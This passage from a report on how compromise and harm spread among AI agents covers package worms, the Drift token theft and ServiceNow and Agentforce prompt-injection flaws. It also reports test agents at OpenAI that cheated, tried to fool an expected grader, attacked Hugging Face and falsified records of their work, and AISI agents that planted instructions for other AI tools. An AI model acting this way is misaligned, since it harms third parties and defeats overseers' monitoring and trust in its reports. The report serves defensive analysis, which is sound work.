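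The sceptic is therefore right about what caused these outbreaks, but the cause matters less for how exposed coding agents are. Whether or not an agent started the outbreak, the worm can steal credentials from an agent on an infected machine and use them to publish poisoned code. The outbreaks are strong evidence about infrastructure that agents share with human programmers, but much weaker evidence about harm that depends on how agents behave. They also fit the view of Papadopoulos and colleagues that attackers often have easier options than persuading a model.

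### Why valid signatures did not help

npm lets a project attach a signed record, called provenance, that shows which source code a package came from and which automated system built it. The record can expose an attacker who steals a password and uploads a package by hand. In March 2026, when attackers compromised axios, a library that programs use to make web requests, the missing record was the clearest warning sign, according to Likhith.

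In May and August, the attackers got the projects' own release systems to publish the malware. All 84 malicious TanStack versions and the poisoned version of keyv had valid provenance records. These records correctly named the system that built the packages, but they couldn't show whether the maintainer had approved the code. Identity checks in agent protocols have the same weakness.

The Next Web reports that every poisoned version in August carried valid provenance. Likhith establishes this only for the maintainer's own packages and writes that the worm published the rest with credentials it had stolen from their owners. A rule that accepted only packages with provenance might therefore have blocked some of the later spread, but it would have let through the packages with the most users.

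Checking what the code did worked better than checking its provenance. VentureBeat reports that Socket's automated scanner flagged all 84 TanStack versions within six minutes of publication. Provenance is still useful after an attack because it shows investigators which release system to examine.

### Removing packages and revoking credentials

Every new copy of the worms had to pass through the registry, which puts its owner, GitHub, in an unusually good position to stop an outbreak. In September 2025 GitHub removed the poisoned packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the malware. The block mattered more for the reproduction number, because it stopped the known worm from using stolen credentials to publish further copies. GitHub credits its own action and that of volunteer maintainers with preventing a far longer series of attacks. GitHub has an interest in that conclusion,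 but it is plausible because the worm had no other way to publish on npm.

Removal was slower in May. An outside researcher noticed the TanStack attack after 20 to 26 minutes, and the maintainers marked the versions as unsafe within the hour, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). npm deleted the files only later that evening. The delay came partly from npm's limits on withdrawing a package that other packages depend on, as devtake explains. These limits stop one maintainer from breaking thousands of programs by deleting a package, but during an attack they also keep the most widely used malicious files available for longer.

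The August timeline shows how little time a registry has to stop a worm. The first public alarm came 42 minutes after the poisoned keyv release, and npm's first removal came 22 minutes later. By then the worm had reached several companies' packages. Snyk (2026) reports that at 11:16 UTC, eight of the first 11 malicious releases were still being installed by default. By 18:10 npm had restored safe versions of all 11, but one package from Picsart and one from Deliveroo still had a poisoned version as the default.

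Revoking a stolen credential stops the worm from publishing with it, but in these waves revoking it too early could trigger further damage. Marinho warns that ChainDrop could leave a trap on a machine, set to run the attacker's commands once the stolen GitHub credential stopped working. The May version could delete the user's files this way, according to an analysis by the security company Wiz, cited by VentureBeat. Marinho therefore advises victims to disconnect the machine first, then preserve the evidence and clean the machine before revoking its credentials.

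Unit 42 disagrees about the danger in August, because the malware in its sample never installed the trap. Disconnecting the machine first is still sensible, since it takes little effort and stops further data theft. But the credentials the attacker already has remain valid, and the worm can use them to keep publishing from elsewhere. A victim who spends two days cleaning a laptop before revoking them may protect the laptop but let the worm spread further.

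GitHub's September 2025 plan included a seven-day limit on the lifetime of one kind of publishing token. This would help if attackers store stolen tokens for later, because the tokens would expire. It does little against a fast worm such as ChainDrop, which reached 433 packages in under four hours.

### Delays and approvals

If registries usually catch malicious versions within hours, developers can avoid most of them by waiting before they install new versions. Several tools now wait by default. Since April 2026, pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, has waited 24 hours, according to Robert (2026). Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates, has waited three days, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026). In October, GitHub added a firewall that checks packages against a company's rules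 before installation, according to Zorz's *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026).

Waiting 24 hours before installing a new version would have avoided the poisoned versions of keyv and Mistral's npm packages. Three days would have been safer for the Picsart and Deliveroo packages, which were still unsafe in the evening. Waiting suits agents because their operators can enforce it in software and an agent loses little by using last week's version.

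The outbreaks of 2026 suggest that malware can be discovered even if everybody waits to install new releases, since automated scanners flagged the May and August releases within minutes without relying on victims. A strict waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, so companies need a way to let them through. Attackers may try to pass off malware as one of these fixes.

npm has also changed what happens during installation. Packages could formerly run their own scripts as soon as somebody installed them, which is how Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop started. Version 12 of npm blocks these scripts unless a project allows them, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains. It came out on 8 July 2026, and ChainDrop spread through installation scripts 27 days later, so many machines evidently still ran an older version or allowed the scripts.

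Blocking scripts does not stop malware that runs when a program loads a package. On 14 July, Microsoft (2026) found such malware in packages from AsyncAPI, a project for describing how programs exchange messages. The poisoned Mistral library for Python worked the same way. According to The Next Web, blocking scripts and waiting a few days would together have stopped most of ChainDrop. The wait probably matters more, since it also protects against malware that runs on loading.

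In July, PyPI began refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old. This protects versions that people already trust from having malicious files added to them. Nobody had confirmed an attack of this kind on PyPI. Robert reports that PyPI expected the change to cause difficulties for only 56 of the 15,000 most downloaded projects.

Requiring a person's approval can interrupt the loop at its central step, the release of a new version. According to GitHub (2026), maintainers have been able since May 2026 to hold back a new npm version until someone approves it with a second proof of identity. With this feature on, a worm with a stolen token could prepare a poisoned version but couldn't release it alone. The feature is optional, though, and it would not help if the person approved the release without checking it, which becomes more likely as agents produce more releases.

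npm still lets some tokens publish without that second proof. These tokens are due to lose the power to publish directly in January 2027, according to The Hacker News (2026). After that, an agent or build server that relies on one will need either a person's approval or npm's trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases straight from a project's own build system. ChainDrop's first packages came through trusted publishing, so the change will close the easier route for a worm while leaving the one that the attacker used for keyv.

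None of these measures covers a project that a developer or an agent copies directly from GitHub. The October campaign used such projects, and removing a package from npm does not remove the settings that attackers have planted in a repository.

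## What happened when agents at AI companies influenced one another?

Agents in AI companies' own research systems have spread harm without the malware that the package worms needed. They did it by writing to one another, often in places that nobody had set up for messages.

To train or test a model, an AI company may run thousands of copies at once on shared machines, each with its own task. Testers often remove some safeguards to find out the most a model can do. The copies are supposed to work alone, but they usually need some common service, such as a server that supplies software packages. If they can all write to that service, they may be able to influence one another through it.

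### How the attack on Hugging Face unfolded

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when some of its agents broke into Hugging Face. Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from the safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates METR could examine and could remove confidential details.

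The agents had been leaving each other notes for two months. On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the shared package server asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board.

A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to a test whose agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server. OpenAI switched to a fresh server on 6 July, which erased the messages, and resumed testing the next day. OpenAI says the incident-response leaders did not yet understand the message board's significance.

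Agents had a new board by 8 July. An agent with an impossible task started the main board at about 23:00 UTC by asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 10 July an agent posted working credentials for Hugging Face, and early on 11 July the same agent found a way to read private files there. Another agent repeated the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in.

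About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran their own code in 41 places in the system that processes Hugging Face's datasets, and copied four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

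When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask about OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about other suspicious activity led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected its agents to the attack and stopped the tests. This was nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, so OpenAI's response came too late to limit the spread.

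### What the agents seemed to want

The agents mostly wanted to pass their test. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, so they looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead they spent days trying to fool the grader they expected, and attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how that grader worked.

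METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It found that 97 hoped to learn about the grader or gain access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers or expected help in return.

METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. They came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two models in the attack and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The counts may also understate how much the agents influenced each other. For example, an agent that went to Hugging Face for information about the grader may have got the idea only by reading the board.

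### Did the agents lead one another astray?

One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it, though some may have done so only briefly. Agents that found the board during the attack joined in very quickly.

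In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Its peers' example may then have helped it justify something it was already inclined to do.

OpenAI's figures indicate that the board attracted a small group of agents that were mostly stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them.

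But cheating on a test is a much smaller step than attacking another company. The cheating was probably a common-cause failure that came from the impossible tasks and from training, rather than something that spread from agent to agent. OpenAI later found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training after probing their surroundings or using improvised channels. Disconnecting the agent that started the main board would not have prevented the cheating, since other agents had started a smaller board hours earlier.

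The attack itself did spread, as other agents copied one agent's discovery from the board. Without the board, a few agents might still have tried to get into Hugging Face, because one had used somebody else's exposed credential to search the site in May. But it is very unlikely that hundreds would have tried on the same day.

Every agent that used the board could read what any other had posted. Some agents had far more influence than others. One with a large computing budget sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to it. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

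It is harder to say whether the agents persuaded each other or only shared useful information. Researchers could test this by giving identical agents the same impossible tasks and the same method of attack, and telling only half of them that others had joined. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports such a test. The warning that nearly stopped the spread in *Mind Viruses* might have been less effective here, because the board offered agents something they were already trying to get.

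An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows that agents can give too much weight to a group's apparent view. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew something that pointed to the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of runs, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%. These were Anthropic's models and the choices were harmless, so the result is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's agents.

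Agents also sometimes restrained each other. One asked on the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning deceiving people to gain access. Another agent recognised the activity on the board as malicious and stayed out of it. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

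### How agents on the board harmed each other

Some agents lost the chance to finish their own tasks because other agents asked them to take risks. On 9 July, one agent urged another to try an experiment that might permanently crash the agent running it. The second agent agreed but never reported back, and its transcript ends soon afterwards. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

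This later became more organised when an agent that assigned work to others told some of them to act as recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. These cases are the best evidence in the incident that agents influenced each other directly, since the volunteers had little to gain from the experiments. However, many volunteers already believed their own task was lost.

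The agents also had trouble telling who was giving orders, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it had not intended. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, and METR counted at least 19 that published keys and 429 signed messages. As with A2A's signed cards, a signature could confirm which agent had sent an order but not whether the order was good. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

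About 7% of the transcripts contained small tests in which agents falsified the record of what they had done. METR found no case where this hid something important, but it could have missed one. Operators rely on such records to identify agents that need repair, so even limited success at falsifying them is a concern.

### What was switched off, and what was not

For the tests, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. It said in a 21 July statement, quoted by Cyber Daily, that the models ran "with reduced cyber refusals". About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

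The systems that read agents' reasoning for signs of trouble were not running on these tests, but the ordinary security tools were, and they raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Anderson's claim that OpenAI had also intentionally disabled its monitoring is therefore too broad. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

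OpenAI says its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An alert would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the test, which staff chose not to do in June. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

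### Messages left for later agents

On 19 July, OpenAI agents running a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage. The keys still worked even though the earlier agents had been stopped, and the later agents used them to regain administrator access to the package server. Agents then took control of other parts of OpenAI's research systems.

Another attempt to use shared storage apparently failed. From 9 July, agents planted a tampered component on the package server under a trusted name, much as the worms did in public package registries. Any test that loaded the component would have run the agents' code, but OpenAI found no evidence that any test did.

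The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with notes between agents later that month. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them. AISI doesn't name the model in this part of its account, but Anderson identifies it as Mythos 5.

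An agent in these tests also planted instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read them. This is a rare public case of an agent trying, without an attacker's help, to compromise agents outside its own organisation. AISI found no resulting harm.

As in OpenAI's tests, AISI had switched off the filters against cyber misuse. It had also deliberately given the agents internet access. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules, but others misbehaved even with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions do not fully explain the misbehaviour. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, although the misbehaviour had begun on 25 July.

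Notes on a public website are harder to remove than notes on a company's own server. OpenAI could erase the board by replacing its server, but AISI had to work with GitHub to remove the notes the agents had left there. Until someone removes such notes, agents from any company can read them.

### When agents have conflicting instructions

Agents can also harm each other without sharing a plan. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Each copy started with no information about the others. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, and ran it 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

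With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts, shut down each other's programs and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. The models differed more in how the conflict ended. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, sometimes after one had forced the others out and then let them back in. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended by force or did not end.

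No attacker was involved, and each agent's instructions were reasonable on their own. Two departments could create the same conflict by giving their agents incompatible instructions for one codebase or database. The truces are encouraging, but an agent can do a lot of damage before it reaches one.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of a model tend to respond more similarly to the same problem than people do, because the copies differ only in their instructions, their tools and what they have read. If those are similar, the copies tend to make the same choice even when they have many options. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of a software project.

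Suppose a model fails in one of every hundred situations. If 100 copies each face a different situation, about one of them fails. If they all face the same situation, usually none fails, but one time in a hundred they all do. The average number of failures is one in both cases, so a company that tracks only the average would miss the risk that every copy fails at once.

Anthropic saw such a joint failure when its agents shared a computer system with limited capacity. Each tried to get its own work through by sending requests as fast as it could. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. The agents chose the same flawed strategy independently, which made this a common-cause failure, but they also harmed one another because each one's requests crowded out the others'.

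Similarity between agents can also help a compromise spread, since a message that works on one copy will probably work on the next. METR noticed that agents on the board often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, and suggests this may be because the agents ran on the same or similar models.

It also makes copies poor at checking each other. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of problems together miss only 1%, but two copies that miss the same problems still miss 10%. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from another developer. METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse agents that included copies of the same model shows why this is sensible, though METR said it could not have covered so much material in the time without AI help.

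Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different instructions and will not all run on Claude. That should be true across a whole economy, but it is less reassuring for a single company that runs 200 copies of the same customer service agent.

### Which of these conditions do ordinary businesses share?

The table compares OpenAI's tests with a typical business. The entries for businesses are partly judgments, since nobody has surveyed all of these conditions.

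| Condition | OpenAI's tests in July 2026 | An ordinary business |
|---|---|---|
| Many copies of one model | About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same model | Common, because one specification can serve many agents |
| A place where all the agents can write | The package server | Common, in the form of shared documents, codebases and chat channels |
| Impossible tasks | No model had solved 22% of the tasks | Likely now and then, for example when a file is missing or a login has expired |
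| Long runs without supervision | Many agents ran for several days | Less common, but growing |
| Tasks that call for hacking | All of them | Rare outside security teams |
| Reduced safeguards | Cyber filters off and reasoning monitors not running | Filters usually on, while monitoring varies |

Businesses have more of the conditions that helped the attack spread than of those that made it so severe. The difference in safeguards probably matters a great deal. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. However, OpenAI was testing its own product. A low rate is also less reassuring in a very large group of agents, since one agent's message was enough to start the main board. Still, a reduction close to that size would make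 a similar attack much less likely in an office.

Links between agents in businesses may also increase as models get better at working together. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. The newer Sonnet 5 worked in shared files much more often and still got most of its changes accepted. Sharing files improves teamwork, but it also gives one agent's mistakes more ways to reach the others.

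Impossible tasks may be the easiest condition to change. AISI is adding checks that its exercises can be solved by the intended route. A business can't check every task in advance, but it can give agents an approved way to report that they are stuck. Few of the OpenAI agents thought of alerting a human, and some of those did nothing because they saw no way to reach one.

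## Can a compromised customer service agent reach other companies?

Customer service agents at different companies often share a supplier, though they have no shared message board like the one OpenAI's agents found. For example, a furniture shop might rent a chat agent from an outside firm for its website. The agent could look up orders in the shop's customer database, open tickets for complaints, send emails, and hand refund requests to a specialist refund agent.

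To do this, the supplier needs standing access to the shop's systems. An administrator at the shop approves the connection once, and the customer database issues a token that the supplier keeps on its own computers. The token works at any time without anybody logging in.

### Where the harm could go

If a customer's message compromises the chat agent, the refund agent receives the same message with the rest of the conversation and may pay out money it shouldn't. The short handovers that Reid and colleagues describe would probably keep this harm from reaching other companies.

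An attack can also spread through the shop's records. If the chat agent copies the attacker's text into a ticket, an agent with more authority may read it later.

An attacker can reach other companies most easily through the supplier, which holds an access token for every client. Anyone who steals those tokens can enter the clients' systems without messaging a chat agent. In August 2025, someone did this on a large scale.

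### The theft from Salesloft's Drift

Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, owned by the sales software maker Salesloft. The internet company Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors get in touch, and had connected it to Salesforce, the widely used customer database where Cloudflare kept its support cases.

The intruder first got into Salesloft's GitHub account. The security company Mandiant found that the intruder copied code and explored Salesloft's systems between March and June 2025, according to a summary in Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that linked Drift to its clients' other software. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in Google's public warning, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the intruder used these tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce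 systems from 8 August until at least 18 August.

The harm spread through stolen credentials, not through instructions passed from one agent to another. The thief didn't need to fool the chatbot's model and didn't exploit any flaw in Salesforce itself.

Cloudflare (2025) gives the most detailed account by a victim. The thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August, spent several days finding out what it held, and on 17 August copied the text of the company's support cases in just over three minutes. Most of the text was contact details and ordinary correspondence, but customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into a support request. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 tokens for its own services, and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

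The thief seems to have mainly targeted such credentials. Larsen and colleagues saw the thief search the stolen data for passwords and for keys to the cloud services Amazon Web Services and Snowflake.

The commonly reported figure of over 700 victims comes from Google. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations* gives it as the number of organisations "potentially impacted", while Larsen later told The Record, in *Salesloft*, that Google knew of at least 700 victims. By early September, only 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the theft affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). The losses also varied a lot. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce data was untouched and that the thief could have reached one email account. The figure of 700 is therefore a good estimate of how many companies one supplier's tokens exposed,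 but it doesn't measure how much each company lost.

### How the companies cut off access

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | The thief starts copying data from clients' Salesforce systems |
| 9 August | The thief reads email at a few clients through a separate product, Drift Email |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce cancel Drift's Salesforce tokens for all clients |
| 23 August | Cloudflare and the software company Workday learn of the problem |
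| 26 August | Google publishes its warning |
| 28 August | Google advises clients to treat every token stored in Drift as stolen, and says it has disabled Drift's connection to Google email |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift returns |

Cancelling the tokens centrally on 20 August shut the thief out of every client's Salesforce system in one action, including those of clients that had noticed nothing. But the thief had already been active for 12 days. Cloudflare heard about the theft six days after losing its data, so its quick response could only limit the consequences. Workday also disconnected Drift and cancelled its tokens as soon as it learned of the problem.

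Salesloft's early notices made the response harder. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice of 20 August asked clients to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without mentioning the stolen tokens. Salesloft also told clients who didn't use Salesforce that they were unaffected. Google's discovery about email disproved this eight days later. Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, according to CyberScoop. Salesloft could cancel the tokens it managed, but clients who had connected tools with their own keys had to replace those keys one by one.

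Cloudflare now replaces the credentials for its outside services every week. The thief used Cloudflare's token for about four and a half days, so a weekly change would have had roughly a 65% chance (4.5 ÷ 7) of falling within that period. However, the supplier has to store the new token, and a thief who is still inside the supplier's systems can take that one too. Frequent replacement is more useful against a thief who has left with a list of old tokens.

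SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that few clients saw the danger coming because they thought of Drift as an approved add-on inside Salesforce. By approving it, they had made the safety of their customer data depend on Salesloft's cloud systems, which they couldn't inspect. This dependence may outlast the contract, since one victim Mandiant identified was possibly a former Drift client, though Mandiant hadn't confirmed this when CyberScoop reported it.

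### Did the harm continue past Drift's clients?

Disconnecting Drift from its clients on 7 August would have kept the clients' data safe, so by the test for telling contagion from a shared fault, the harm spread from Drift to the clients. Drift was a hub, and a single compromise of it reached hundreds of companies in one step.

For the outbreak to keep growing, each of those companies would have had to give the thief access to more than one further company on average. Support cases are a plausible route, because they contain credentials that belong to a company's customers. Cloudflare found a hint that the thief was trying this. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce system, the thief tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to one of its customers, but the token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, but suggests that the thief may have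 found it in another Drift client's data.

One failed attempt is weak evidence of how often such a second step succeeds. The companies published most of their statements within weeks of the theft, too early to show whether anyone used the stolen credentials in later break-ins.

Disconnecting a system also leaves its copies of the data in place. When Salesforce cut off Salesloft's other products as a precaution, Salesloft told clients that its AI agents, which research potential buyers and personalise emails, would keep working from the records they had already copied. There was no sign that anyone had tampered with those records, but if someone had, the agents would have kept using the false information after the disconnection.

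### Agents that call on each other inside one company

The Drift theft is strong evidence about suppliers, but it doesn't show whether service agents can mislead one another. The best public research on that question concerns ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for help desks and other internal services. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find each other and share work even if nobody has linked them. When an agent can't complete a request, the platform looks for another agent on the same team that can. Agents that a company adds to the same chat channel join one team by default, often without the administrator realising it.

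Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, showed that this could let an attacker use a harmless agent to reach a powerful one. In his main test, a ticket-sorting agent read a ticket that contained a prompt injection, then got a second agent to copy confidential text to where the attacker could read it. In other tests, agents gave an attacker administrator rights or sent data out by email. The agents could do this because they work with the permissions of whoever started them, which in the main test was an administrator. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on in all the tests.

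ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello doesn't dispute this. He told The Hacker News (2025) in November that the finding was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow's position is reasonable if a company deliberately chose to let its agents cooperate, but weaker if it accepted the default settings without knowing what they did.

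Companies can fix the problem in their own settings. AppOmni recommends that they require a person to approve any action that changes records or sends email, and that they divide their agents into small teams. Twelve agents in one team have 12 × 11 = 132 one-way links between them, while four teams of three have only 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. An agent that sorts tickets can then no longer call on one in another team that edits the whole database. With these changes, people have to handle more requests themselves. AppOmni also recommends its own monitoring product, so it has an interest in the problem, but neither change requires buying anything.

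This is the clearest customer service case of one agent leading another to do harm, but it was a test, and all the agents belonged to one company.

### Instructions that customers leave in a database

Noma Security found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. It affected companies that use a Salesforce feature to save submissions from a public web form in their customer database. A stranger could submit a prompt injection through the form, and it would stay in the database until an agent read it. The agent might then send customer data to an outside address. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and it received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025).

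Salesforce had a fix in place by 8 September, six weeks after the report. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* explains that Agentforce agents can now send their output only to web addresses on a trusted list. Salesforce also told Hackread that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area".

The fix blocks one way for data to leave, but an agent can still misread a customer's text as an instruction. The fix fits David C's advice to limit what an attacker could do, but it does less to protect other agents in the same company. For example, a misled agent could still write a false delivery address into an internal record without sending any data outside the company. Noma's finding involved only one agent, so it does not show how often a second agent would act on such a record.

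### One secret in every client's system

Costello's next finding at ServiceNow affected many companies at once. ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, can only follow procedures that a developer has laid out, for tasks such as resetting a password. ServiceNow later opened it to AI agents, partly to support A2A. AppOmni found that the new connections used the same secret in every client's system. The shared secret and a weak identity check together allowed an outsider to pose as a client's employee and give orders to that client's agents.

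AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. The flaw became public in January, when ServiceNow's entry, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared in MITRE's official list of software flaws. ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited it, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026).

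An attacker would have had to enter each client's system separately, and one client's agents would not have compromised another's. The vulnerability was a shared weakness of the kind that causes common-cause failures. AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, which is hard to assess because there are no known victims. But the case weakens the argument that chatbots with fixed procedures are safe. The procedures were still fixed, but the supplier had added a way around them that most clients probably didn't know about.

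### Incidents in 2026

The largest public incident of 2026 involving a customer service agent harmed the service's users. Outside attackers exploited Meta's AI-assisted tool for recovering Instagram accounts. The Maine Attorney General (2026) reports that the breach began on 17 April, that Meta discovered it on 31 May and that it affected 20,225 people. The Decoder reports that Meta disabled the chatbot, cancelled the password links the attackers had obtained and made the affected users choose new passwords.

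Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a vulnerability in the recovery system. According to Devitt's *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts* (2026), Meta's lawyer maintained that the tool itself "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug. If that is right, a model better at resisting manipulation might not have helped. The reports describe no spread to other agents or to other companies' systems.

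ServiceNow also had several serious flaws in 2026. On 5 June it fixed one that somebody had used to read some clients' data, according to OffSeq's *ServiceNow Patches Vulnerability Exploited Against Some Customers*. In July the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security relayed reports that attackers were exploiting another, in *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-693)* (2026). A third, in ServiceNow's AI platform, could have let an outsider run code and change clients' data. ServiceNow knew of no attacks that used it, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18885* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government database. None of the notices mentions agents misleading each other, but these platform flaws matter here because many companies' agents run on ServiceNow.

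### Do narrow tasks keep the risk low?

The risk may be low because most service agents have narrow tasks, many follow fixed procedures, and usually only one is active at a time. Agents at different companies also have little reason to talk to one another, so a worm that spread by messages from one shop's chat agent to the next would soon run out of contacts. Its reproduction number is probably well below 1.

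This argument is convincing for messages, but an agent with a narrow task can still have broad access. Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors get in touch, yet the token behind it gave access to the text of every support case. Someone who steals such a token can do more than the chatbot normally does.

Untrusted customers are another concern, because anyone can write to a service agent as often as they like. Suppose a supplier has 500 clients with 400 chats a day each, and one chat in a million contains a prompt injection that works. The supplier's agents would handle 200,000 chats a day and be compromised about once every five days. Each compromise would normally expose only one client, and perhaps only one customer's records. A break-in at the supplier would be much rarer but could expose all 500 clients at once. A client that tests its own chat agent thoroughly learns something about the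 risk from prompt injections, but almost nothing about the larger risk of a break-in at the supplier.

The size of the larger risk depends on how many companies share a supplier, and there seems to be no public study of market shares for service agents. The available figures suggest considerable concentration. SecurityBrief US reports that 8,400 businesses use ServiceNow, though not all of them use its agents. Suppliers also rely on other suppliers. For example, Salesloft announced in 2026 that two more companies, Ada Chatbot and 1Mind, would process data for its services, including Drift. Two businesses that use different chat agents could therefore still depend on the same underlying supplier.

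As with protocols, concentration means one repair can protect everybody. ServiceNow fixed the shared secret within a week, and clients hosted on its servers didn't have to do anything. But a fast repair can't recover data that a thief has already copied, and copying Cloudflare's support cases took three minutes.

On this evidence, a compromised service agent is unlikely to reach other companies by itself, but a compromised supplier can reach hundreds. The most useful precaution is therefore to limit what the supplier's token can access. If the furniture shop has 50,000 old cases and 40 open chats, a token that covers only the open chats would expose 40 cases at a time instead of 50,000. The chat agent would then have to ask for more access to look up last year's order, which is presumably why many companies grant the broader token.

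## Could a compromised trading agent set off other trading agents?

Trading agents don't need a shared supplier to harm agents at other firms, because each one reacts to prices that the others' trades move.

### How one sale triggers another

Many traders limit their losses by setting a program to sell when a price falls past a certain point. Suppose a share costs £100, every 1,000 shares sold lower the price by £1, and other firms' agents together sell 800 shares for each £1 fall.

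1. A faulty agent sells 1,000 shares, and the price falls to £99.
2. That fall triggers sales of 800 shares, and the price falls to £98.20.
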